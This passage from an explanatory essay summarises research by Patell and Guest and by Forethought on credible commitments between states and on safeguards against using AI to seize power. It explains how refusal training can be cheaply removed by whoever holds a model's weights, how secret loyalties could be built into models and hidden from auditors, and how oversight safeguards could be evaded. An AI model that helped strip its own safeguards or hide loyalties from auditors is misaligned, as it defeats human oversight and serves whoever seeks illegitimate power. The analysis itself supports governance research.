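| Sunk cost | Spending money now to show good intentions | Now, whatever it does later | None, since he pays and waits |
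| Installment cost | An expense that continues for years | Later, whatever it does | None |
| Reducible cost | A deposit that it gets back for keeping its word | Now, with a refund for restraint | Restrains him if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from domination |

Their formal appendices explain the last column. A rising state's leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival can't tell which. The leader sends a signal, such as a pledge, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate the rival. Suppose each side would lose 0.3 in a war, the rival would lose 0.9 if dominated, and an aggressive leader would gain 0.5 from dominating. A pledge keeps the peace if the leader would lose at least 0.5 by breaking it, because then even an aggressive leader does at least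 as well by keeping it.

A smaller penalty has no effect, and the pledge doesn't show which kind of leader made it. An aggressive leader benefits from making the same pledge as a restrained one, since it protects him from attack until he is strong enough to break it. Patell and Guest find one exception, which occurs when an aggressive leader is so afraid of rivals catching up that he would rather fight now than leave his advantage unused. A restrained leader can then set himself apart by accepting a penalty of at least 0.8 for breaking his word, which the aggressive leader would refuse.

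Even then, sunk costs do not make the promise believable. The payment would have to exceed 0.8 to deter the aggressive leader from making it too, and a restrained leader would rather fight the war, which costs him only 0.3.

### Power that grows and leaders who change

Advanced AI makes it hard to design penalties for breaking a promise. One difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty must still hurt a state after it has become far stronger. Foreign governments can punish broken promises today because states have to deal with each other again, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need to deal with the others. A deposit that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

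The type-shift problem is that the leader who promised restraint may change or leave office. In the example, the rival keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance of facing an aggressive leader later is at most one in three, which is its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If it thinks the chance is higher, it fights even if it believes the current leader's promise. Gaining great power may itself change what leaders want, and no leader's past shows how he would behave with it.

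Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make abuse impossible rather than just discourage it. A state could build AI that lacked the dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them even when its operator asked. A rival would have to verify both that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Ordinary research by permitted systems might still produce new weapons. A safe system might also help build an unsafe successor unless it refused to work on any successor without the same limits. Nobody knows how to guarantee that refusal over many generations.

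Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals aim to make the penalty for breaking a promise large and automatic. A state could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its word. States could build weapons that can fire only after an attack, which Patell and Guest call active shields, though both sides would have reason to deceive the sensors. Or a detected first strike could automatically shut down the attacker's own data centers. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they don't claim that it should.

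### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the other side will get it, and whether that side would use it for domination. In the example, a rival that is sure of the first two keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance of the third is at most one third. If it puts each of the first two at 80 percent, it can accept about a 50 percent chance that the leader would use the advantage to dominate, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. Measures that lowered the rival's estimate of that chance from 80 to 50 percent would then prevent a war without convincing anyone that the leader was harmless.

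For this reason Patell and Guest also recommend modest steps, such as diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over the use of force. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. But doubt can disappear as AI improves, and measures meant to reassure can cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead adversaries to expect such weapons soon.

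Promises between domestic factions have one advantage over promises to foreign governments. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to another country, but they would have more reason to punish him for breaking a promise about their own rights. But the type-shift problem is built into democracy, since a new president can reverse much of what the last one promised.

### Safeguards inside a country

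Forethought proposes safeguards that would stop anyone from using AI to seize a state, and these can also keep rivals from acting early. Suppose the army in the opening example would have a 0.4 chance of winning later with shared control of military AI and a 0.2 chance without it. The army can get 0.4 of the prize by striking now. Waiting would get it up to 0.52 if the safeguard lasts and up to 0.36 if the president removes it, so the army waits as long as it thinks the chance of removal is below 75 percent. If a fight would destroy only a tenth of the prize, that limit falls to about 6 percent.

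These limits apply only if the army learns of the removal too late to strike. If it could see the president dismantling the safeguard and still strike in time, it would lose nothing by waiting, whatever the odds. A safeguard that takes months and many people to remove is therefore worth more than one that a single order can cancel.

Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should answer to many different officers, or that orders to large groups of them should need several officials' approval, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. It also suggests that several suppliers should provide the systems, and that they should not all rely on one developer's AI. A president who can dismiss officers and choose their replacements could easily undo most of the shared command. Replacing the suppliers would take longer and involve more people who might object.

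Developers can also train models to refuse certain requests. A model could put the law above any leader's orders, refuse to help build a hidden loyalty into another model, and, in Forethought's more tentative proposal, refuse to fire on the country's own citizens. As Patell and Guest note, anyone who holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, can remove such training at little expense. That includes the company's leaders and any government that seizes a copy. To make tampering harder, Forethought would require several people to approve access to the weights and to review the code. It would also store a digital fingerprint of the approved model in several places so that changes can be detected. A leader who wanted to remove the refusals would then need accomplices or would risk exposure.

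Outside auditors could search models for secret loyalties if they had the training data, the code and access to the models' internal workings. A company can withhold these, and a government can classify them or replace the auditors with its own people, but others see the refusal and can treat it as a warning. Audits are least reliable when one project is far ahead, because it would know more about hiding a loyalty than any outsider knew about finding one.

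Legislatures and courts could have the same information, with members of all major parties included. But a president can often get around such a requirement without repealing it. Patell and Guest describe how American law lets him limit reports of covert action to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or delay them if he gives reasons. One failed war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by machines. Repealing a law is slower and more visible because it requires a majority and a public vote, but a president whose party controls the legislature may have the votes.

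Company policies are the easiest safeguards to adopt and to drop, while laws are harder to pass and to repeal. Forethought is particularly hopeful about governments and AI companies signing contracts whose terms the software itself enforces, because neither side could remove those terms alone. But a government can choose another supplier, as the Department of War did when Anthropic insisted on its exceptions.

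A safeguard against one faction can strengthen another, as Hadshar warned of audits and government oversight. A company's contract that stops a president from misusing AI also gives the company a veto over him. Barring companies from unsupervised weapons research leaves that research to the government. A single national project might protect its models from theft and reduce the pressure to cut corners, but the whole state would then depend on one provider whose work nobody else could check.

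Someone has to decide what a model's rules mean in unclear cases. If the model follows its authors' intentions, the authors gain power nobody gave them. If it defers to a committee, Forethought warns, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text itself, a plotter may find a loophole. Forethought's firmest advice is to test the rules on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

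Safeguards that outlast the people who created them carry a similar risk. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for making AI systems pass a rule on to every later generation could also lock in malicious principles. A ruler could use it to entrench his power, so his rivals would have reason to act before he wrote the rule.
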